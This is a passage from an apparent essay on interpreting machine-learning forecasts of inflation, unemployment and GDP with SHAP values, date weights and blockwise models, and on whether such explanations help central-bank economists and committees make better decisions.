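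Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that an analyst who saw the weights for 2020 could have removed the implausible contributions and avoided a forecast of deflation. But they judged plausibility after the event. An analyst in early 2021 might have found the 1970s equally implausible and removed the episode that helped most. In 2022, several models wrongly forecast that the economy would shrink in early 2023 because they gave heavy weight to plausible analogies, namely the 2008 crisis and earlier periods of fast interest-rate rises.

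#### What the weights avoid and what they keep

The calculation uses only the actual inputs, so the analyst does not have to choose a background sample or run the model on combinations of inputs that never occurred. It also does not divide importance among correlated indicators. For example, adding an exact copy of the production series to an ordinary regression leaves every date's weight unchanged. However, similar dates do share weight, so a single quarter's weight can understate the importance of an episode. The study's charts therefore show four-quarter averages, much as an analyst would group correlated indicators.

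Different models still give different explanations, and retraining can change the weights. The weights also don't show why two dates are similar. In an ordinary linear regression, the weights depend only on the indicators, so forecasts of inflation and unemployment from the same data use the same weights. SHAP helps because it can show whether oil prices or employment moved the forecast, while the weights show which years the forecast drew on. Goulet Coulombe has split the weights of a boosting model into a part from its linear steps and a part from its trees. One application is the forecast of US housing starts for September 2022, when mortgage rates had roughly doubled in under a year.

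### Relevance-based importance

*Relevance-Based Importance* (Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington, 2024) uses similar weights to rank indicators. Czasonis and Turkington work at State Street Associates. Kritzman heads the investment firm Windham Capital Management and teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management.

In their method, a past date is more *relevant* if it resembles today and if both dates are unusual. Using all dates gives the same forecast as a linear regression, with the weights derived above. Czasonis and colleagues instead drop the least relevant dates, repeat the forecast with many subsets of the indicators, and average the results, counting forecasts with a better *fit* more heavily. Fit depends mainly on the squared correlation between the weights of past dates and their outcomes. An indicator's importance is the average fit of the forecasts that use it minus the average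 fit of those that do not.

This measure estimates how much an indicator adds to the reliability of a single forecast before the outcome is known. SHAP values of the forecast don't measure reliability, and the performance-based Shapley value can't be calculated until outcomes are known. The measure also handles some effects of collinearity. In a simulation, Czasonis and colleagues gave three indicators the same effect and made two of them 90% correlated. The usual t-statistics were 2.8 and 2.2 for the correlated pair and 5.1 for the third indicator. On a comparable scale, the measure gave 7.7 and 7.5 for the pair and 4.9 for the third.

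But like conditional SHAP, the measure can assign importance to an indicator that has no effect of its own. In another simulation, such an indicator scored 5.1 because it was correlated with two useful ones, although its t-statistic was −0.3. The measure is therefore better for finding informative data than for finding out which inputs a model uses.

It also works only for forecasts made with its own prediction method, so a central bank could not apply it to an existing forest. In a test on the volatility of US share prices from 2005 to 2023, the method's forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the outcomes, compared with 0.25 for linear regression. The test did not include forests or boosting, the models that economists usually explain with SHAP. An analyst who adopts the method could still use SHAP to show how far each indicator moved the forecast and in which direction.

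### Models built to be readable

Buckmann and Potjagailo would have economists decide what a forecast should be divided into before they train the model. They sort the indicators into blocks, each of which stands for an economic force, and add up the blocks' contributions:

$$F(x)=f_1(x_{\text{block }1})+\dots+f_K(x_{\text{block }K}).$$

In a blockwise model, indicators can interact within a block but not across blocks. If an analyst treats each block as one player, its marginal SHAP value is its contribution minus its average contribution. If the analyst instead groups indicators after training, as in the European Central Bank's model of trend inflation, the groups may interact, and Shapley's rule divides those interactions between them. Combining values from different months in different blocks does no harm in a blockwise model, because no block's contribution depends on another block's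 indicators.

The economist can also fix the direction of an indicator's effect with a *monotonicity constraint*. Depending on the direction chosen, a rise in the indicator can then never lower the forecast, or never raise it, if the other indicators stay the same.

#### UK inflation

Buckmann and colleagues used both ideas to forecast monthly UK consumer price inflation with 54 indicators from 1988 to 2024. Their blocks are an inflation trend, global demand, domestic demand, global supply and domestic supply. Many activity indicators appear in both a demand and a supply block, with opposite constraints. For example, unemployment below its trend can only raise predicted inflation in the demand block and can only lower it in the supply block. Training starts from the 2% inflation target and adds one small tree per block in each round, in random order.

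The table shows the typical error in a walk-forward test, relative to an autoregression with two lags. Values below 1 are better than the autoregression:

| Forecast | Period | Blockwise model | Standard boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly inflation, 1 month ahead | 2000–2019 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | 2020–2024 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Monthly inflation, 12 months ahead | 2000–2019 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
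| | 2020–2024 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Annual inflation, 12 months ahead | 2000–2019 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | 2020–2024 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

At one month ahead, the structure hardly reduced accuracy. At twelve months, it made the forecasts less accurate in the stable years and more accurate after 2020. The gain comes from a single surge in inflation, so it is weak evidence that theory improves forecasts in general. Buckmann and Potjagailo say it might, because constraints can stop a model from learning chance patterns in a short sample. They also describe an earlier study of US bond returns in which a blockwise neural network did at least as well as an unrestricted one.

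#### A different account of inflation

In the blockwise model, global supply problems drove the initial surge in UK inflation and then spread to domestic supply. Demand contributed mainly through a tight labour market. The trend rose later, as households came to expect inflation above 4%. SHAP applied to an ordinary boosting model could attribute part of the forecast to unemployment, but it could not divide that part between demand and supply.

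The constraints make this division possible, but they also affect the result. When Buckmann and colleagues removed them and put all activity indicators in one block, that block no longer showed weak demand pulling inflation down in the 2008 financial crisis. An economist would expect that effect, but it appears in the constrained model partly because the constraints require demand indicators to behave as theory predicts.

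The data may not determine how large each part is. Suppose a one-point rise in unemployment changes predicted inflation by −0.3 points through demand and +0.1 through supply, for a net effect of −0.2. Effects of −0.5 and +0.3 would satisfy the same constraints and give the same forecasts. The training procedure then determines the split, as it does for correlated indicators in ordinary boosting. Buckmann and colleagues use many indicators and variation over time to separate the two effects. They found that blocks trained earlier received larger shares, although the rises and falls in each block's contribution stayed similar. They describe the model as predictive and not fully structural, so its demand and supply contributions are not estimates of causal effects.

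The account of the surge also relies on hindsight, because the researchers trained the models behind it on random parts of the whole period. In the walk-forward test, the model underpredicted the surge, and the contributions from domestic demand and global supply were smaller.

SHAP remains useful inside the blocks. It showed that when the labour market was very tight in 2022, the labour market indicators each added 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points to monthly inflation, at an annual rate, although they usually contributed almost nothing. Collinearity can still distort how SHAP divides credit within a block, but this doesn't change the block's total. An economist can also combine blocks with weights on past dates. The neural network that forecast inflation well in 2021 has separate blocks for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, real activity and commodity prices.

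### What-if analysis

A policymaker may care more about how the forecast would change if the economy weakened than about how much each input contributed to the current one. In a *what-if analysis*, the forecaster keeps the same trained model, changes several inputs together in a plausible way and computes a new forecast. Changing them together matters when indicators are correlated.

Take the four models from the discussion of retraining, which forecast almost equally well from the growth of production ($x_1$) and employment ($x_2$). Both indicators have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose production falls by 2. In the data, employment would then typically fall by 1.8:

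| Model | Change in forecast if only production falls | Change in forecast if both fall |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | −2.0 | −3.8 |
| $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| $1.9x_1$ | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| $1.9x_2$ | 0 | −3.4 |

The models' forecasts differ completely for a fall in production alone, but they are almost the same for a joint fall. What-if analysis therefore avoids much of the instability that collinearity causes in rankings, as long as the scenario resembles the past.

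A plausible scenario can be unlike anything in the data. A strike might cut production by 2 and leave the employment figures unchanged. In the example, employment would be more than four standard deviations above its usual level for such weak production. The training sample would almost certainly contain no such month, so we could not use it to decide which row of the table to believe.

The result also depends on how the forecaster chooses the scenario. Copying the changes in all indicators from an earlier recession keeps the combination realistic, but assumes that the next recession will look the same. Using a second model to fill in the other indicators adds that model's errors. If the oil price jumps in March, the lags, growth rates and moving averages for later months also have to change.

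A direct forecast further limits which assumptions the forecaster can test. A model that forecasts unemployment twelve months ahead uses only today's data, so the forecaster cannot enter next spring's oil price. The forecaster can assume values for every indicator up to next spring and run the model from there, but the result is a forecast for the following spring.

The answer may not be causal even if the path is plausible. For example, the inflation model that learned a positive coefficient on the policy rate would wrongly forecast lower inflation after a rate cut.

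Forecasters can also change part of the model instead of its inputs. Buckmann and colleagues replaced the trees in one block at a time with a linear regression. With a linear labour market block, the contribution of labour market tightness changed substantially in both periods of high inflation, the early 1990s and the early 2020s. Linear supply blocks made little difference. These tests show where the model's explanation of inflation depends on nonlinear effects, but the researchers had to retrain the model for each one.

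SHAP can divide the change in a what-if forecast among the indicators, using today's actual values as the background. For the joint fall in production and employment, SHAP attributes −2.0 to production and −1.8 to employment if the model is $x_1+x_2$, but the whole −3.8 to production if the model is $1.9x_1$. A committee could rely on the total with some confidence, but not on how SHAP divides it.

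## Do explanations lead people to trust forecasts rightly and decide better?

An economist or committee shown a model's attributions still has to decide how far to rely on its forecast. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people make this judgement, mostly with online workers, property experts and fraud analysts. Many of these experiments measure how much people trust the model. A central bank also needs to know whether its staff follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and whether their final decisions improve.

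### More trust can leave accuracy unchanged

Suppose an economist expects inflation of 2% in each of two months, and a model forecasts 3% both times. Inflation turns out to be 3% in one month, so the model is right, and 2% in the other, so it is wrong. After seeing the model's forecast, the economist moves part of the way towards it:

| | Move towards the model when it is right | Move towards the model when it is wrong | Average error (points) |
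|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Explanation that raises trust | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Explanation that exposes the mistake | 80% | 20% | 0.2 |

Extra trust reduces the error in one month and increases it by the same amount in the other. If the model were right in three months out of four, the same extra trust would reduce the average error to 0.35 points, but the bank might get that benefit by showing the economist the model's past accuracy. The error would fall to 0.2 only if the explanation helped the economist tell good forecasts from bad ones.

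To measure whether explanations lead people to trust forecasts rightly and decide better, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without the model. A survey about trust can't show that, so *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) favours comparing decisions with and without AI support case by case.

SHAP values may not help readers much to tell good forecasts from bad ones, because analysts compute them without using outcomes. A forecast that turns out wrong can have the same SHAP chart as one that turns out right. Readers can spot the mistake only if a contribution looks odd, and noticing that takes knowledge from outside the chart.

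### People who adjust sales forecasts

Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, describes the experiment closest to a forecaster's daily work. Feddersen aimed to recruit 240 online workers in the United States who had, or wanted, jobs in management or sales. Each played a product manager and reviewed a model's 14-day sales forecasts for three foods sold at Walmart. They could change any number in the forecasts before approving them.

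Some workers saw only past sales and the forecast. Others also saw the forecast broken into parts, and another group could redraw those parts as well. For Memorial Day 2016, the model started from a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, for a forecast of about 70. These parts add up to the forecast, as SHAP values and their baseline do, but they are terms of the model itself, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

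Showing the forecast's parts reduced harmful adjustments and made them less variable. Letting people redraw the parts made their changes vary widely and did the most damage overall. Yet workers were most satisfied with the screen that had no explanation, and their comments suggested that the detail could overwhelm people without training. A bank that chose its charts by staff preference could therefore pick the wrong ones.

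The payment scheme limits what the experiment can show. Workers earned 20 cents for each percentage point by which they improved on the model, up to a dollar per product, and lost nothing if they made the forecast worse. Even workers who trusted the model therefore had a reason to try changing its forecast. Feddersen also expected most changes to make forecasts worse, because people without extra information seldom improve on a statistical forecast. The experiment shows that a breakdown can reduce needless changes, but provides little evidence on whether it helps people correct a faulty model.

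Professional forecasters often have information that a model lacks. Feddersen's review of earlier research describes a UK pharmaceutical company where managers' large downward adjustments improved sales forecasts. Their upward adjustments, especially small ones, made the forecasts worse on average. A forecaster who knows about a coming strike or tax change has a good reason to override a model that doesn't include it. If the model already includes it, a forecaster who adjusts for it counts the same news twice.

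SHAP could help prevent economists from counting a shock twice when they adjust a model's forecast. Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 3.0%, and SHAP attributes 0.5 percentage points of that to a rise in the oil price. An economist who has read about the oil shock but sees only the total might add another 0.5 points. The SHAP value shows that the forecast already includes the shock.

Collinearity can make this check fail. In the earlier model that forecasts from production and ignores employment, marginal SHAP assigns employment a value of zero. But an economist who lowered the forecast because employment was weak would count the slump twice, since weak production had already lowered the forecast. The sales managers in Feddersen's experiment did not have this problem, because the model's parts represented the calendar and the trend, not overlapping indicators.

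### People who estimate house prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions.

People who saw the small model's coefficients could predict its estimates better, but they did not follow it more closely. Seeing the coefficients also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. Better attribution methods alone would not solve this problem, because a linear equation with visible coefficients is already as faithful an explanation as anyone could provide.

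In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), property professionals estimated asking prices for German apartments on their own, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and a breakdown of each prediction by feature. In a separate experiment, laypeople played an investment game with similar kinds of help. The breakdowns changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information. They also changed people's beliefs about what mattered in general, and those beliefs then affected their decisions in related tasks.

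People were more likely to learn these lessons when the explanation fitted their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. An economist who believes that tight labour markets cause inflation might likewise treat a large SHAP value for unemployment as confirmation and dismiss a small one as a fault of the model.

### Shapley values and professional analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested Shapley values on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on payments, loans, income and maternal health, and decided whether each case was risky. In some reviews they saw a chart of Shapley values with short written reasons, and in others they saw no explanation.

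The researchers compared eight ways to treat an input as unknown, and the table shows four. An odds ratio above 1 means that correct decisions (for accuracy) or higher ratings (for confidence) were more likely than without an explanation. The odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| How the method fills in unknown inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
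| Marginal: draws them together, regardless of the known inputs | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal: draws each one separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52* |
| Conditional: draws them given the known inputs | 0.99 | 1.58* | 1.23 |
| Mean baseline: sets them to their averages | 1.05 | 1.49* | 1.17 |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from 1.*

None of the eight methods reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. If participants felt highly confident in half of the cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean they felt highly confident in 61% with one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The warning is reasonable, though greater confidence would not harm people who had been underconfident.

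The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit. For conditional Shapley values, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy odds ratio is about 0.68 to 1.44. If participants judged 80% of cases correctly without an explanation, that interval would put their accuracy with one between 73% and 85%. These figures also average over cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so a gain in one group could hide a loss in the other.

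Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) separated the two groups in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, using tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This matches the middle row of the inflation example, where trust rises but accuracy doesn't improve.

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP may affect how confident readers feel. In the fraud study, conditional values raised confidence most, although they can credit an input that the model ignores. Marginal values, which describe how the model uses its inputs, had no clear effect. An institution that chose the method that made readers most confident might therefore choose the one less suited to checking the model.

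The researchers also could not predict people's reactions from the usual technical scores. Confidence was lower when explanations were more selective, concentrating the credit on a few inputs. This complicates Buckmann and Joseph's case for a small set of indicators, which rests partly on the idea that people prefer explanations with few causes. Fewer indicators may still make a model easier to check, but a bank would have to test whether its staff find the result more convincing.

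#### Do specialists read SHAP charts correctly?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed and interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The participants looked for common problems in data and models using either the SHAP software or a model designed to be readable. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

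This matters for the Bank of England workflow, which would show analysts every chart on the assumption that they can read them. Published research contains similar errors. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes business researchers who treated SHAP values as evidence about customers. One study used them to infer which smartphone features people prefer, although the values described how a model used those features to predict an outcome. Economists make the same mistake if they read the SHAP value of the policy rate as the effect of monetary policy.

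### When explanations improve decisions

In some experiments, explanations did improve people's performance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model. Factory workers inspected electronic products for defects, and radiologists checked chest X-rays for signs of disease. Adding heatmaps to the AI raised performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists.

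Explanations of economic forecasts are more likely to help with faulty data or a known special event than with an ordinary forecasting error. If a SHAP chart shows that industrial production strongly influenced a forecast of next year's unemployment, an economist can check whether the production figure is correct and whether something unusual, such as a strike, explains it. But these checks don't show whether the forecast is right. By contrast, an inspector using a heatmap to find scratches can look at the highlighted area and see whether there is one.

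*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier experiments and found that, on average, people did better with explained AI than on their own. But it found no effect from adding explanations to the AI's predictions. The 2026 fraud study is consistent with this second finding, while the heatmap experiments show that it does not hold for every task.

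#### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also improve decisions by misleading people. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers modelled how people respond to a recommendation and its explanation, then altered the explanations to steer people towards better decisions. People who saw the altered explanations were significantly more accurate than people who saw SHAP or LIME explanations in three tasks, which involved working with census data, predicting reoffending and detecting bias.

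The researchers could also steer people towards worse decisions, and people often did not notice anything wrong with the explanations. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation was faithful. A committee that wants to know what its model relied on would have to reject even a manipulated explanation that improved decisions, because it could not use that explanation to find the model's faults.

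Staff can now ask a language model to turn SHAP values into a paragraph for a briefing, and such summaries can also persuade readers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes these narratives as "trust heuristics" rather than decision aids. In its test, a judge sorts a model's prediction into one of four classes by the size of its error, from under 5% to at least 30%. The judge sees the inputs, SHAP values and accuracy figures, with or without the narrative.

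That test is useful because it measures whether a reader can tell a good prediction from a bad one. It covers 60 predictions but uses only two judges, apparently language models, so it can't show how a committee would react. It does isolate the effect of the narrative, because both groups get the same SHAP values. Without that control, a central bank could credit the narrative with a benefit that came from the SHAP values.

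### Would economists at a central bank do better?

None of these experiments tested central-bank economists or members of an interest-rate committee. The property experts and fraud analysts are closer to them than online workers are, but they still make different kinds of decisions. So the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would in a central bank.

Economists might use explanations better than the online workers who priced apartments, because they know much more about their data and the events behind it, such as the Canadian benefit payments of 2020. Committees also discuss forecasts, so one member may notice what another misses.

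In the fraud study, however, professional analysts were not measurably more accurate than the other participants. Their odds ratio for accuracy was 0.94, with a standard error of 0.17, so they could have been somewhat better or worse. Some of their cases also came from outside their field. This is weak evidence about expertise in general, but it gives no reason to assume that professional status protects people from misleading explanations.

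Economists also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. The 37 participants in the fraud study each reviewed about 100 cases. An economist who judges one forecast a month would need more than eight years to judge as many. If the model forecasts twelve months ahead, the economist has to wait another year for the last outcome. In the meantime, the forecaster may have retrained the model or the economy may have changed.

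A central bank could test its own staff without waiting that long. Each economist would write down a forecast from past data, see the model's forecast and then give a final one. In a random half of the cases, the model's forecast would come with SHAP values. The test could use data from other countries with the dates removed, so that the economists would not recognise the episodes.

The number of economists needed depends on how large and how consistent the benefit is. If SHAP values reduced an economist's average error by 0.05 points, and the measured improvement varied between economists with a standard deviation of 0.10, a little over 30 participants would give the test an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A large central bank could find that many, but a small one might need partners.

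### What central banks do

The Czech National Bank has compared a machine-learning model with its economists in live forecasts of current-quarter GDP growth. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports on a speech by the bank's governor about these forecasts. The model is a random forest of 1,000 trees that uses dozens of early indicators, including electricity consumption and truck traffic. Since 2023, the bank has produced both sets of forecasts on the same day from the same data.

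The economists had an average error of 0.21 percentage points and the forest 0.22. The economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, while nobody adjusted the forest's forecasts. The comparison could have covered at most about 15 quarters by late 2026. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, an average error of 0.22 over 15 quarters would have a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence that either forecasts better.

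The figures also can't show whether explanations helped, because the bank did not compare economists who had them with economists who did not. According to EconoTimes, the governor expects the forest to become more accurate than the economists soon, but the speech also contains the line "The judge remains human." If the forest does become more accurate, the economists will need to know when their judgement still improves on its forecasts, and they can't learn that from an average error.

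The bank's clearest example of an explained forecast is *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026), which uses Shapley values to answer the criticism that machine-learning tools are "black boxes". Domestic activity, foreign producer prices and the exchange rate made large contributions to the forecasts, as an economist would expect in a small open economy. The paper also forecasts parts of the price index separately, which shows that food and fuel cause much of the short-term movement, while core inflation changes more slowly.

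The way their model weights outcomes could confuse a reader of the Shapley values. The model forecasts a range of outcomes and then averages points in that range, with weights that depend on recent accuracy. Suppose all the weight is on the middle of the range, at 2%. If a quarter of the weight moves to a high outcome of 4%, the forecast rises to 2.5% even though no indicator has changed. The change would appear in the baseline and the indicators' contributions, so a briefing should report the weights as well.

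The European Central Bank uses machine learning to forecast inflation and to assess inflation risks in real time (Mustacchi, 2026, *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*). The ECB has said that humans must remain firmly in control, but this statement of policy does not show that staff can recognise a bad forecast.

Plausible Shapley values are not evidence that explanations improve decisions. Economists would have had a reason to investigate the Czech contributions if they had looked strange, but because they look sensible, economists may accept them without checking whether another equally accurate model would produce a different explanation.

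### What supervisors expect

Supervisors have had to be more specific about explanations because they oversee the models of commercial banks and insurers. Their rules do not apply to a central bank's own forecasts, but central banks face similar problems. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviews six guidelines on model risk from five countries.

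Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability directly. The others imply it, for example by requiring staff to document a model's logic or by expecting directors to know enough about a model to challenge it. The guidelines also require stricter checks for riskier models and count complexity as a risk, so they require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that SHAP and similar methods can always meet this demand. They warn that explanations may misdescribe the model, change sharply after small changes in the data, or look plausible while misleading people. They also note that there is no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct. The simulation by Bank of England staff raised similar doubts about explanations when inputs are correlated.

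They propose matching the requirements to the risk and the audience. A supervisor may need several methods and technical documents, while a customer may only need to know that the bank would have approved a mortgage if the customer's debt had been 15% lower. The equivalent for a policy committee would be a what-if forecast, such as what inflation would be if oil prices fell by 10%, provided the analyst also changed the related indicators.

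A short explanation can leave out what the reader most needs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from insurance supervisors in which driving history had a 40% impact on a customer's premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer can't tell from these figures whether a good driving record lowered the premium or a bad one raised it. Shapley shares also leave out the direction of each factor's effect.

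The paper also proposes letting firms use some complex models that fall short of the standard for explanations. The model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and the gap in explainability would have to be limited. Firms would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight and an automatic stop in extreme conditions.

This rule would be demanding in forecasting. In the Bank of England's unemployment study, the evidence that boosting beat a simple equation one year ahead was weak, so a committee following the rule might prefer the equation. Three years ahead, the random forest's advantage was much larger, so the committee would have a stronger case for using it.

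None of these safeguards measures whether people understand the explanations they receive. Frequent stability tests could detect a ranking that changes after retraining, and monitoring could detect growing errors, but neither would show that directors had mistaken SHAP values for causes. Supervisors could check understanding by asking a firm to show that its staff can use the explanations to find planted faults.

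### Who answers for the forecast?

Mustacchi argues that human oversight means little unless people can understand, question and reject a system's output. A model can influence an interest-rate decision long before the committee meets, by making some risks look important and others minor. So although the committee votes and formally answers for the decision, accountability has to cover the analysis too.

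Explanations help a committee question how a model reached its forecast. In the earlier example, where a high policy rate adds one point to an inflation forecast of 3%, a member who sees the SHAP value can ask whether the forecast would still hold after a rate cut. The 3% figure alone would have given the member no reason to ask. Explanations can also reveal a data error or an indicator whose meaning has changed.

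The same breakdown can protect a weak forecast from scrutiny. Staff who favour one account of the economy could pick, from several equally accurate models, the one that supports it. Every number in the chart would accurately describe that model, but committee members could examine the chart closely without learning that the other models exist.

Setting a rule for choosing the model before anyone sees the explanations would make such selection harder. Staff could also show how much the contributions vary across retrained models. Attolico (2025), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, argues that high-stakes use requires both interpretability and a robust measure of uncertainty. The committee needs a measure of uncertainty for the explanation too, since a contribution of 0.4 points means little if retraining can change it to zero.

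Mustacchi proposes that institutions record what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. This record would let an institution reconstruct how a forecast was used in a decision without having to publish every model, and would prevent staff from changing their reasons once they know the outcome.

Asking people to justify their own changes may also improve the forecasts. In an experiment from 2000 that Feddersen reviews, requiring forecasters to request an adjustment or give a reason for it reduced harmful changes while preserving useful ones. Economists would then record why they departed from the model, before the outcome is known, alongside the model's explanation.

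With such a record, the bank could divide the average error of its adjusted forecasts by that of the model's original forecasts. A ratio below 1 would mean that the adjustments had helped. The ratio for the Czech GDP figures is about 0.95, but the economists there also used other models, so the small gain can't be attributed to adjustments alone. If the bank also showed staff SHAP values for a random selection of forecasts and recorded which ones they had seen, it could compare the ratios for forecasts with and without explanations.
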